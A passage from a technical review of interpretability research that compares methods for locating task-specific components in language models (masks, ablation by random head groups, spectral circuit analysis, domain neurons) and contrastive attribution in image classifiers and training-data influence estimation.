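| Neurons, random | 4.7% | 23.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Masks over single weights suppressed the target facts with almost no side effects. Masks over whole neurons damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did, even though training penalised such damage. Bayazit and colleagues suspect superposition is the cause.

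They also trained masks without some of the losses, on three of the sets. Without knowledge maintenance, perplexity rose by 21,141 on the target facts but also by 1,698 on other facts, compared with 378 and 1.6 for the full objective. Perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed, so the mask would have seemed specific to a researcher who checked only ordinary text. Without language maintenance, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 25.9 instead of 0.5. How specific a mask is therefore depends on the maintenance data, and choosing those data raises the same difficulties as choosing comparison tasks.

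Different masks can also succeed for the same facts. Masks trained from different random starting points shared only 3 to 4 per cent of their weights. Removing three such masks together raised target perplexity by 1,984, compared with 379 for one mask on average, so each mask had missed some of the relevant weights. Joint training could also select two components that affect other tasks in opposite directions, since removing both together could be safe even though neither is specific to the target.

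Elhelo and colleagues adapted the method in 2026 to models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, with masks over attention heads and MLP neurons. Their target is a single fact in a single format, such as the official language of a country as an open question. The loss has four terms:

- Necessity rewards masks whose removal brings the probability of the right answer down to chance.
- Sufficiency rewards masks whose stored activations restore the answer when placeholders replace the subject of the question.
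- Specificity penalises any effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.
- Sparsity keeps the mask small.

The specificity term handles the choice of comparisons well because it controls for content and format separately. Penalising harm to other facts in the same format helps keep out of the mask, for instance, components used for multiple-choice questions in general. Penalising harm to the same fact in other formats helps keep out everything else the model stores about the country.

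For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating the selected parts reduced accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8 per cent. Putting the stored activations back into a prompt without the country's name recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. Elhelo and colleagues excluded parts that an earlier mask for the same fact had used. This rule forced the masks to be disjoint, but they were almost disjoint without it.

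Formats that ask the model to produce an answer separated better, on average, than formats that ask it to choose or judge one. The producing formats averaged 0.11 and the choosing and judging formats 0.21, on a scale where 0 means that ablation completely disables the target and affects nothing else. The choosing and judging formats may share more of their components.

A mask's specificity also depends on whether the model reasons in writing before answering. When Gemma-2-9B answered questions about the countries of landmarks directly, ablating a format's own parts reduced accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent, while ablating another format's parts reduced it by at most 8 per cent. When the model reasoned in writing first, ablating the format's own parts reduced accuracy by 12 to 30 per cent, and ablating those of the most damaging other format reduced it by 11 to 31 per cent. Written reasoning seems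 to use the parts for several formats at once, including parts that are specific to one format under direct answering.

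## Sorting components by their importance across many tasks

Training a mask makes the comparison with other tasks part of the search, so a researcher has to repeat the search for every target. It takes less compute to score many tasks separately and then sort the components by how many tasks each one matters for.

### Neurons that respond to one language

An early example treats each language as a task. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang and colleagues applied the entropy rule from the previous section to models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM to find MLP neurons that are active mainly in one or two languages. Selecting neurons by activity alone gives much less specific sets. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used a baseline that selects every neuron that stays active throughout all of a language's sentences, and the resulting sets were large and overlapped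 across languages.

Low entropy shows that a neuron is active selectively, but the model's output may not depend on it. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) tested this by using low entropy to select neurons for English and 11 programming languages, then switching them off. If the selected neurons serve one language, perplexity should rise most for that language, but for some languages it didn't. The method worked especially poorly for C# and Java, which closely resemble several other programming languages. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed other languages more than the one the neurons were selected for.

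The rule can also miss language-specific neurons, because it records only whether an activation is above zero. Suppose a neuron is active on 80 per cent of tokens in both Spanish and Italian, but its value is usually near 0.5 in Spanish and near 3 in Italian. The neuron clearly separates the languages, but its activation frequency doesn't show this. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations. It measures the area shared by two languages' probability curves, which is 1 if the curves are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

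A text's language is often mixed up with its other properties, such as the culture it describes. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separated the two by ablating culture-specific neurons with and without those that also respond to a particular language. Ablating only the purely cultural neurons still produced about 76 per cent of the rise in perplexity seen when the language-responsive ones were included.

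### Finding attention heads by removing random groups

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) score attention heads by how much accuracy a model loses without them, rather than by their activity. They remove random groups of heads and then work out the individual effects, because ablating one head at a time would require a full run of the test for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads.

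For example, suppose a model normally scores 80 per cent, but scores 50 per cent without heads A and B, 50 per cent without A and C, and 80 per cent without B and C. If the heads' effects add up, head A accounts for the whole loss, even though no run removed A alone.

With M runs and N heads, the method looks for effects x₁ to x_N that minimise:

(1/2M) Σ (observed accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ Σ |xⱼ|

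The predicted accuracy for a run is a constant plus the effects of the heads missing from that run. Lasso regression estimates these effects with a penalty on non-zero values, so most of them become zero. It can estimate 1,024 effects from 100 runs, provided that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. The task depends on the heads with the most negative effects.

Bair and colleagues got the best results by balancing the groups so that every head was missing from about the same number of runs. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, they removed about 2 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's heads in each of 100 runs, so each head was missing from only about two runs. Ablating the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the top five found by ablating each head alone. Choosing the heads one after another, and rescoring the rest after each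 choice, gave a larger drop of 55.4 points but took 5,120 runs.

The saving is smaller if a researcher also has to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues suggest trying 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with three group sizes, and keeping the combination whose top heads do the most damage when ablated. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs, more than the 1,024 needed to ablate each head once.

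### The effect of removing five heads

The main experiments cover six instruction-tuned models and four abilities: maths, writing code, swearing and rhyming. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. "General" is the average change on four broad tests of common sense, reading and knowledge (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU). All changes are in percentage points.

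| Model | GSM8K before | Change without five maths heads | General | MBPP before | Change without five code heads | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | −40.6 | −1.0 | 58.4 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | −40.8 | −1.3 | 46.2 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | −22.8 | −1.0 | 32.2 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | −23.3 | −0.2 | 36.0 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | −60.5 | −1.0 | 37.6 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
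| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | −31.7 | −0.7 | 53.6 | −49.0 | −1.8 |

Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6 points on average. Mean ablation of the selected heads lowered accuracy nearly as much as zero ablation (36.3 points versus 40.6), so the disruption that zeroing can cause explains little of the result.

The maths heads don't seem to be tied to one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads selected on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums, by 60.2 points. Two heads, L15H13 and L16H21 (layer and head numbers, counting from 0), caused most of this drop. Earlier research had found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. The selected heads are necessary for maths but far from a complete circuit, since the model performed poorly when most of the other heads were removed.

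The evidence for the other abilities is weaker. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, and the results vary widely between repeated searches. In Qwen-2.5-14B, for instance, the number of swear words fell by 33 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Averaging the general tests can also hide a large drop on one of them. For the code heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average drop was 3.7 points, but the drop on HellaSwag was 9.1 points.

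The model also chooses between given answers in the general tests, but has to write a program in the code tests. A head that helps with any long answer could therefore look specific to code. This is less likely to explain the maths heads, because they also matter for plain sums. The detailed results list only the general tests and the ability the heads were selected for, so they don't show whether the maths heads matter for code.

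The table gives little support for Bair and colleagues' conclusion that abilities are more localised in larger models. In the Llama models, the five maths heads account for 69 per cent of GSM8K accuracy at 1 billion parameters, 62 per cent at 3 billion and 52 per cent at 8 billion. Among the Qwen models, the mid-sized model has the largest loss on GSM8K.

The search also recovers only some of the heads that one-by-one ablation ranks highest. The table shows the average share of those heads that the search found for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B.

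| Runs | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Bair and colleagues point out that only two heads matter much, so the order of the rest is mostly noise. This explains the low figures for the top five and top ten, but not for the top two. In the published list for GSM8K, L15H13 comes first and L16H21 only fourth. Ablating five heads allows for such ranking errors, but some of the "maths heads" in each set then probably have little to do with maths.

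### Universal heads and the filter

Some heads appeared repeatedly in the searches for different abilities. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and removed them from the results before measuring specificity. They found one to four in each model except Qwen-2.5-3B, all in the first two layers.

The table compares two of the universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the head that ranked first for maths. Each row shows the change in accuracy after ablating one head alone.

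| Head | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| L1H29 (universal) | −77.3 | −37.9 |
| L1H31 (universal) | −77.2 | −25.8 |
| L15H13 (maths) | −28.1 | 0.0 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems. On MBPP, it answers every question with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. The head appears to support coherent answers in general, so removing it lowers maths accuracy along with performance on other tasks.

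Calling these heads "universal" is still an overstatement, because they matter to many of the tests but not all of them. Ablating L1H29 has almost no effect on swearing or rhyming, and ablating L1H31 lowers MMLU by only 0.2 points. Ablating L0H3 in Qwen-2.5-7B lowers scores by more than 40 points on both maths and code but by only 5 on the general tests.

The filter in Bair and colleagues' search compares tasks. Like a loose version of set difference, it discards heads that rank highly for several of them. They stress that the search has no contrastive objective and doesn't look for heads that affect only one task, which is true of the regression, since it uses one task at a time. The two universal heads above would rank far ahead of L15H13 by their effect on GSM8K. Including either one among the five would have lowered scores on the general tests by tens of points instead of 1.0.

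However, the filter can't explain all of the specificity. Bair and colleagues list no universal heads for Qwen-2.5-3B, yet removing its five maths heads lowers its score by 31.7 points on GSM8K and only 0.7 on the general tests. In this model, ranking heads by their absolute effect on one task was apparently enough to find fairly specific ones.

Bair and colleagues give no numerical criterion for a universal head, so it is also unclear how strict the filter is. L14H12 remains in the final lists for both swearing and rhyming in Llama-3.1-8B. A filter based on recurrence can also remove only heads shared among the tasks a researcher includes.

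A further experiment shows how easily this could mislead. Bair and colleagues searched for heads that hold hazardous knowledge, using the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of a multiple-choice benchmark called WMDP. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating L0H14 lowered biology accuracy by 41.1 points and barely affected maths, code or ARC Challenge. It would look like a biology head if MMLU weren't among the tests. But MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects in the same format as WMDP, fell by 36.7 points. The head seems to serve a particular kind of multiple-choice question, whatever the subject. (The paper's list of WMDP heads for this model is evidently a copy of the list for Llama-3.1-8B, since it includes layers that the smaller model doesn't have.)

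The opposite mistake is to assume that a component is specific because it doesn't recur. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from inputs in different frequency bands and separated the connections that all the circuits share from those found in only one. Adding one band's own connections to the shared core improved accuracy on every band. A search may find a useful connection for one set of inputs and miss it for another, so a connection's absence from the other circuits is weak evidence that it is specific to one band.

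### Why the heads look specific when circuits do not

The results seem to contradict Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to a task. Both studies used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, but they removed very different things from it.

| | Bair and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Heads only | Heads and MLP blocks |
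| Number removed from Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 672 | 57 of 700 (for addition) |
| Score | Measured loss of accuracy | Gradient-based estimate of the effect on the output |
| Components shared across tasks | Filtered out | Kept |
| Test of specificity | Damage to general tests | Damage from other tasks' circuits |

The choice of components probably matters most. Most components shared by Li and Subramani's circuits are MLP blocks, which Bair and colleagues never ablate. Removing those blocks can do so much damage that also removing a few specific heads in the same circuit adds little, so both results could be true of the same model.

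The scoring method also favours Bair and colleagues' heads. Bair and colleagues select heads by how much accuracy drops when the heads are missing, then evaluate them by the same measure. A gradient-based score only estimates the effect of switching between two prompts, and a component can score highly on it without being needed for a correct answer.

Addition was the exception in Li and Subramani's experiments, where it showed some specificity, so their results agree fairly well with Bair and colleagues' on arithmetic. Li and Subramani didn't test code, swearing or rhyming, and Bair and colleagues didn't test name completion or Boolean logic, so arithmetic could still be unusually localised.

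### Comparing directions with Spectral Circuit Analysis

A component can matter to two tasks but do different work in each, which a count of tasks would miss. Spectral Circuit Analysis, the method Zhang and colleagues use to rank components without corrupted prompts, has a second stage meant to detect this. This stage uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, which show how changing each weight would affect the task. Its 168 units in GPT-2 small are the 144 attention heads and the two weight matrices of each MLP block.

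1. The method starts from the same gradients that it uses to rank components, averaged over paraphrases for each of a task's 100 examples.
2. It stacks the averaged gradients for all the heads in a layer, and separately those for the layer's MLP matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, then finds the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the gradients' total squared length.
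3. It keeps the part of these directions that involves a single component's weights. This gives every component a subspace (a set of directions) for each task.
4. For every pair of tasks, it measures how far the component's two subspaces overlap.

If U and V are matrices whose columns are the directions for two tasks, the overlap is:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / (number of directions in the smaller subspace)

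The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. For two single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so directions 60 degrees apart overlap by 0.25. An overlap of 1 means one subspace contains the other.

The method compares each overlap with that of random subspaces of the same size, but almost any similarity between two tasks will exceed this baseline. The expected overlap of two random subspaces is the number of directions in the larger one divided by the number of weights. A head in GPT-2 small has 98,304 weights in this analysis, and 100 examples can produce at most 100 directions, so random overlap averages about 0.001 or less. The published algorithm also doesn't use the comparison in any later step.

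What does matter there is the overlap multiplied by the component's importance to both tasks:

weighted overlap = √(importance for task 1 × importance for task 2) × overlap

If a head's importance is 0.8 for one task and 0.2 for another, and the overlap is 0.5, the weighted overlap is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A component then goes through three tests in order, and the first one it passes determines its label:

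- Universal: the average weighted overlap across all pairs of tasks is at least 0.20.
- Family: the average within one family of related tasks is at least 0.10, and exceeds that of every other family by at least 0.05.
- Task-specific: the component is much more important to one task than to the next, and its weighted overlap between that task and any other is at most 0.15.

Components that fail all three tests are called "mixed". The third test can't be quite right as published, because it requires the ratio of the highest importance to the second highest to be at least 0.30, and this ratio can never be below 1.

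### Results on twelve tasks

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. Its rankings of heads for single tasks were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG on nine tasks and somewhat worse on the other three. They also compared the tasks' gradients and found four groups: number comparison (years or prices), subject–verb agreement, facts about countries, and tasks involving gender. Name completion and coloured objects did not join any group.

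Nine heads in layers 0 to 2 were universal, while the heads specific to a family or task were mostly in layers 7 to 11. To test these sets, Zhang and colleagues restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with each set and measured the change in the logit difference, which they call lift. They compared this lift with the lift from random sets of the same size. In the table below, an effect on another task counts as significant if it is at least two standard deviations from the random average.

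| Set (number of components) | Lift on its own tasks | Significant effects on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Universal (9) | 0.86 to 4.51 on all twelve | None possible |
| Comparing numbers (2) | 0.32 and 0.40 | Name completion −0.50, coloured objects −0.30, capitals −0.13, citizenship −0.05 |
| Subject–verb agreement (2) | 0.53 to 0.80 | Gender bias 2.20, gendered pronouns 0.95 |
| Facts about countries (1) | 0.59 and 0.82 | Professions −0.11 |
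| Name completion (6) | 0.67 | Coloured objects −0.53 |
| Capitals (1) | 0.40 | Gender bias 0.42, citizenship 0.27, four others 0.06 to 0.09 |

The paper's text describes some of these sets as more specific than its table shows. According to the text, the number-comparison heads affect all ten other tasks by less than one standard deviation. The table marks four of those effects as significant, two of them at more than five standard deviations, and the effect on name completion is larger than either effect on number comparison. The text makes the same claim for the name-completion heads, but the table marks their effect on coloured objects as significant. These side effects are all negative, so each set raises only its own tasks, but a component that strongly lowers another task's score is still relevant to that task.

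Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the side effects of the capitals head and the agreement heads. They suggest that the model reuses the agreement heads to match pronouns with the people they refer to. This is plausible, but the heads affect gender bias about three times as much as any agreement task, so grouping them as an agreement family doesn't reflect their largest effect.

These labels depend on the task families the user supplies beforehand, because the method can't assign a component to a family that isn't on the list. A test in the appendix included all twelve tasks but only two families, number comparison and agreement. Of the 168 components, the method labelled 64 as number comparison, 60 as agreement, 30 as universal, 14 as mixed and none as task-specific. A component that serves agreement and pronouns equally could count as an agreement component in this test, because there was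 no pronoun family to compare against.

The number of universal components also depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.16 changed the labels of 36 components, and raising it to 0.24 changed 16. Changing any of the other cut-offs by 20 per cent affected at most three. Zhang and colleagues consider the method robust because they regard the families as the main result. But the universal label is the least stable part of the method, and a researcher who wants to remove shared components needs to know which ones are universal.

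The evidence for the universal set was much weaker in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The set consisted mostly of heads in layers 9 and 10, and its lift was close to zero or negative on most tasks. On the two gender tasks where it had the largest effects, a random set of 22 components did better. The sets for name completion and coloured objects had almost no effect on any task, including their own. Noisier gradients in Pythia may explain part of this, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The result was clearer with a head for facts about countries, which had a lift of 0.30 on capitals and 0.39 on citizenship.

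### Neurons that serve a domain

Han and colleagues made the largest comparison across tasks to test whether language models divide work among their parts as the human brain does. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that depend on different brain networks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. The physical tasks include deciding whether an object will float, and the social ones include inferring how someone feels.

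Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last position before the answer. They included only prompt pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly, and considered only neurons with positive scores. Among the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent on average, more than four times the overlap between tasks from different domains. When the tasks were grouped automatically by their overlap, without information about the domains, the groups largely matched the four domains.

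To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues selected them on one task and ablated them during another. The ablation replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative prompt, which has a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
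|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose many tasks supply about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally would lower the average to 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning is not statistically significant.

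This kind of ablation could understate the harm to other domains, because it has no effect on neurons with the same value on both of a task's prompts. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. Damage across domains stayed below 1.5 points, so other domains don't seem to depend on a constant signal from these neurons. But damage within domains also shrank, to between 1.5 and 3.7 points for physical and social reasoning under zero ablation. The model evidently doesn't depend much on these neurons for these tasks, even though giving them misleading values can change its answers.

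Similar prompts don't seem to fully explain why tasks in the same domain share neurons, although seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and social tasks often mention people and feelings. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity instead of neurons, none of their four similarity measures recovered the domains nearly as well. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than their prompt similarity would predict. In GPT-2 small, which fails almost all the reasoning tasks, the neuron analysis separated language from the rest but didn't clearly distinguish the three kinds of reasoning. Separating all the domains therefore seems to require a model that can solve the tasks.

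The separation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. The table shows how the overlaps (averaged over six models) and the losses (for Qwen2.5-32B) change as the circuits grow.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Loss within domains | Loss between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
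| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

When each circuit contains 5 per cent of neurons, ablating another domain's circuit does more than a third as much damage as ablating the domain's own. Random sets of this size would overlap by only 2.6 per cent, so the neurons further down the ranking include many that several domains share. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits also became less specific as they grew.

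Han and colleagues selected all these neurons by absolute score, without filtering out shared ones. This separated broad domains when the sets of neurons were small, but it didn't separate tasks within a domain, because neurons selected for one task did considerable damage to the others. The experiment also left out the damage that each task's neurons do to that task, so it can't show whether any of them matter more to one arithmetic task than to the others.

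## Contrastive attribution in image classifiers and training data

Pixel attribution scores an image's pixels by how much they contribute to a classifier's decision, and training-data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to a model's prediction. Both of these older methods have the same problem as component scores, which is that a few items tend to score highly whichever decision or prediction is being explained. Researchers had published corrections for both years before Li and Subramani proposed relative scores for components.

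### Why heat maps for different classes look alike

An image classifier gives every class a score, and a heat map marks the pixels that contribute most to one of those scores. If a photograph contains a zebra and an elephant, the map for "zebra" should mark the zebra. Gu, Yang and Tresp tested whether this holds for layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that RelP later adapted to language models, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). In three well-known image networks, the maps for the three most likely classes were almost identical. A map for ten classes picked at random from the top 100 looked much the same.

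Gu and colleagues' explanation is that the image determines most of the route relevance takes back to the pixels, whichever class the researcher picks. On any image, many neurons in these networks output zero and receive no relevance. Max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, pass relevance only to the neuron that had that value. The forward pass determines which neurons output zero and which values are largest before anyone chooses a class. Choosing a different class changes how much relevance each neuron receives but hardly changes which neurons receive any.

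### Subtracting the opposite class

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early correction. Its basic method, excitation backpropagation, assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen class and passes it down through the layers. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their activations times the connecting weights, ignoring negative weights.

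The contrastive version adds an imaginary opposite class, such as "non-elephant", by reversing the signs of the elephant weights in the last layer. It passes both classes down one layer, subtracts the second result from the first, and sends the difference through the rest of the network. Because these remaining steps are linear, this gives the same result as subtracting two finished maps. The method then sets negative values to zero.

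Suppose "elephant" has a positive weight from a trunk neuron and a negative weight from a stripe neuron. Each neuron gets half its input from its own pixels and half from the outline of the animals. The elephant map then puts 0.5 on the trunk and 0.5 on the outline, and the non-elephant map puts 0.5 on the stripes and 0.5 on the outline. Subtracting the second map from the first cancels the outline and leaves only the trunk above zero.

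Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps with a pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest point falls on the named object. The table gives accuracy in per cent on difficult images from the VOC07 and COCO collections, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present.

| Network | VOC07, plain | VOC07, contrastive | COCO, plain | COCO, contrastive |
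|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 52.9 | 61.7 | 27.7 | 37.0 |
| VGG16 | 55.1 | 66.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| GoogleNet | 60.4 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

The gain depends on putting the two signals on a common scale. When Zhang and colleagues left out the step that makes each neuron's shares add up to 1, GoogleNet's contrastive accuracy on VOC07 fell from 72.3 to 41.6 per cent, well below the plain method's accuracy.

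Contrast also made the maps worse for drawing a box around the main object in a picture. The error rate was 38.7 per cent with the plain map and 57.0 per cent with the contrastive one, which usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object. Contrast does not help when the most distinctive feature belongs to a different object. Taps often appear with sinks, and in one example the map for a sink marked the tap.

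Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, which Gu and colleagues introduced two years later, subtracts at the pixels instead. It computes a complete map for the target class, subtracts another for the opposite of that class, and sets negative values to zero. It again defines the opposite at the last layer, either by negating the target's weights or by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes. Both maps start from the same score, and relevance propagation keeps the total constant, so they need no further scaling.

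To measure the gain, Gu and colleagues covered a small patch around each map's highest point and recorded how far the target class's activation fell. In AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for the plain method and 0.209 for the contrastive one with evenly spread scores. In VGG16, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.371 to 0.384. Guided backpropagation, an older method whose maps hardly depend on the class, outperformed both in VGG16, with a drop of 0.448. This can happen because the test measures only the drop in the target class's activation, and covering pixels that support several classes can also lower that activation substantially.

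Spreading the penalty evenly can assign relevance to the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the input that matters and shift it to another input. The even split gives every other class the same weight, however low the probability the network assigns to it.

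### A recent test of class sensitivity

The problem persisted after these corrections. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested five widely used heat-map methods on four image networks. For each image, it compared the top 5 per cent of pixels for the most likely class with the top 5 per cent for the runner-up. A method passed if the median overlap between the two sets was significantly below 50 per cent. This standard is lenient because two random sets would overlap by about 5 per cent.

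Grad-CAM, probably the best known of the five methods, passed on only one network, and none of the five passed on all four. Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, passed on all four. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in that average direction. The same projection could remove shared directions from a task's component scores.

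Complete removal could leave almost nothing if the target's gradient closely matched the average. Williamson and colleagues found no such case among 4,774 maps, but they counted a remainder as near zero only if it was below a millionth of the original gradient's length (or a ten-thousandth in a looser check), so they would not have counted a remainder of 1 per cent.

CASE was also about as good as the other methods at finding pixels that affect the network's confidence, except on VGG-19. On that network, covering the pixels CASE ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for ScoreCAM. (The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE, but its table shows a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++, 0.102.) Williamson and colleagues conclude that the pixels that best separate two classes aren't always the ones that most affect the network's confidence.

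### Training examples that influence everything

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test case would change if one training example had more or less weight in training. The formula is:

influence = g_test · H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the training example, g_test is the gradient on the test case, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Giving the example more weight changes the model's parameters by −H⁻¹g per unit of extra weight.

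Mislabelled and unusual examples have a high loss, which usually means a large gradient and a large parameter change. Such a change is likely to affect many test cases, even if it isn't well aligned with any of them. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, looked up the most influential training example for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They found only 2,704 different examples, and the model gave the labels of these examples an average probability of 0.168.

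RelatIF divides the influence by the size of the parameter change:

relative influence = influence / |H⁻¹g|

The division follows from a limit on how far the parameters may move. An example that moves them far reaches the limit with only a little extra weight, so its influence shrinks in proportion. A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead, and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself.

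Take two test cases whose losses fall fastest in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three invented training examples.

| Training example | Parameter change | Length | Influence on tests 1 and 2 | Relative influence on tests 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (6, 8) | 10 | 6 and 8 | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| Typical example A | (2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | 2.4 and 0.7 | 0.96 and 0.28 |
| Typical example B | (0.7, 2.4) | 2.5 | 0.7 and 2.4 | 0.28 and 0.96 |

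The outlier has the most influence on both tests. After the division, A comes first for test 1 and B for test 2.

On the handwritten digits, RelatIF returned 8,582 different examples instead of 2,704, with an average probability of 0.929. Barshan and colleagues then removed the top example for each of 100 test images and retrained the model. With ordinary influence, the loss on the test image changed by 0.0106 on average, and the combined change across the training set was 0.879. With RelatIF, the figures were 0.0084 and 0.080. Removing RelatIF's examples therefore had about four-fifths as much effect on the test image and about a tenth as much on the training set.

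A model that guesses the language of a surname shows the difference. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Nasikan", while RelatIF returned "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov". Barshan and colleagues add that someone cleaning up a dataset may well want to see the misclassified names too.

### Gradient directions common to a task

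Dividing by length doesn't help if many examples' gradients point the same way. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* when they traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter language model back to its training text. Their queries used templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and the top results were often passages that resembled the template but were unrelated to the fact.

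TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers and multiplies it by R^(−1/2), where R measures how large the gradients tend to be in each direction. If R is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the gradient's component in the first direction shrinks to a tenth of its size and its component in the second stays the same. TrackStar then scales every gradient to length 1, much as RelatIF does, and takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training passage's gradient.

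The new step is the choice of R:

R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train

R_train comes from the training passages and R_eval from the queries. A direction that is large in most queries, such as one for the template, has a large value in R_eval, so it shrinks. Using R_eval alone would inflate directions that are rare among the queries, so Chang and colleagues set λ to shrink only about the top 1,000 directions.

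The parts of the method were tested on 5,415 facts, with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences to search. Each fact scores 1 if the highest-ranked sentence stating it comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores. The last column shows how much the probability of the right answer rose after one training step on a retrieved sentence.

| Method | MRR | Rise in probability |
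|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Also corrected for gradient size, with R from training text only | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar, with mixed R | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| BM25, a keyword search | 0.592 | 0.41% |

Scaling to length 1 made the largest difference. Mixing the queries into R clearly helped to find sentences that state the fact, but barely increased the retrieved sentences' effect on the model. Even that small increase surprised Chang and colleagues, because the correction penalises sentences that help with the whole task, and those might also raise the right answer's probability. They suggest that the correction mainly removes noise. Keyword search remained much better at finding the fact, although the sentences it retrieved affected the model less.

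Studies from 2026 suggest that surface features still dominate many of these scores. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. After a correction for noise, gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 for different benchmarks in similar formats, but about zero for the same benchmark in dissimilar formats. Cosine similarity already ignores gradient length, so a correction like RelatIF's would leave this format signal in place. Kim and colleagues didn't test TrackStar, whose mixed R is designed to shrink such a signal when all the queries share a format.

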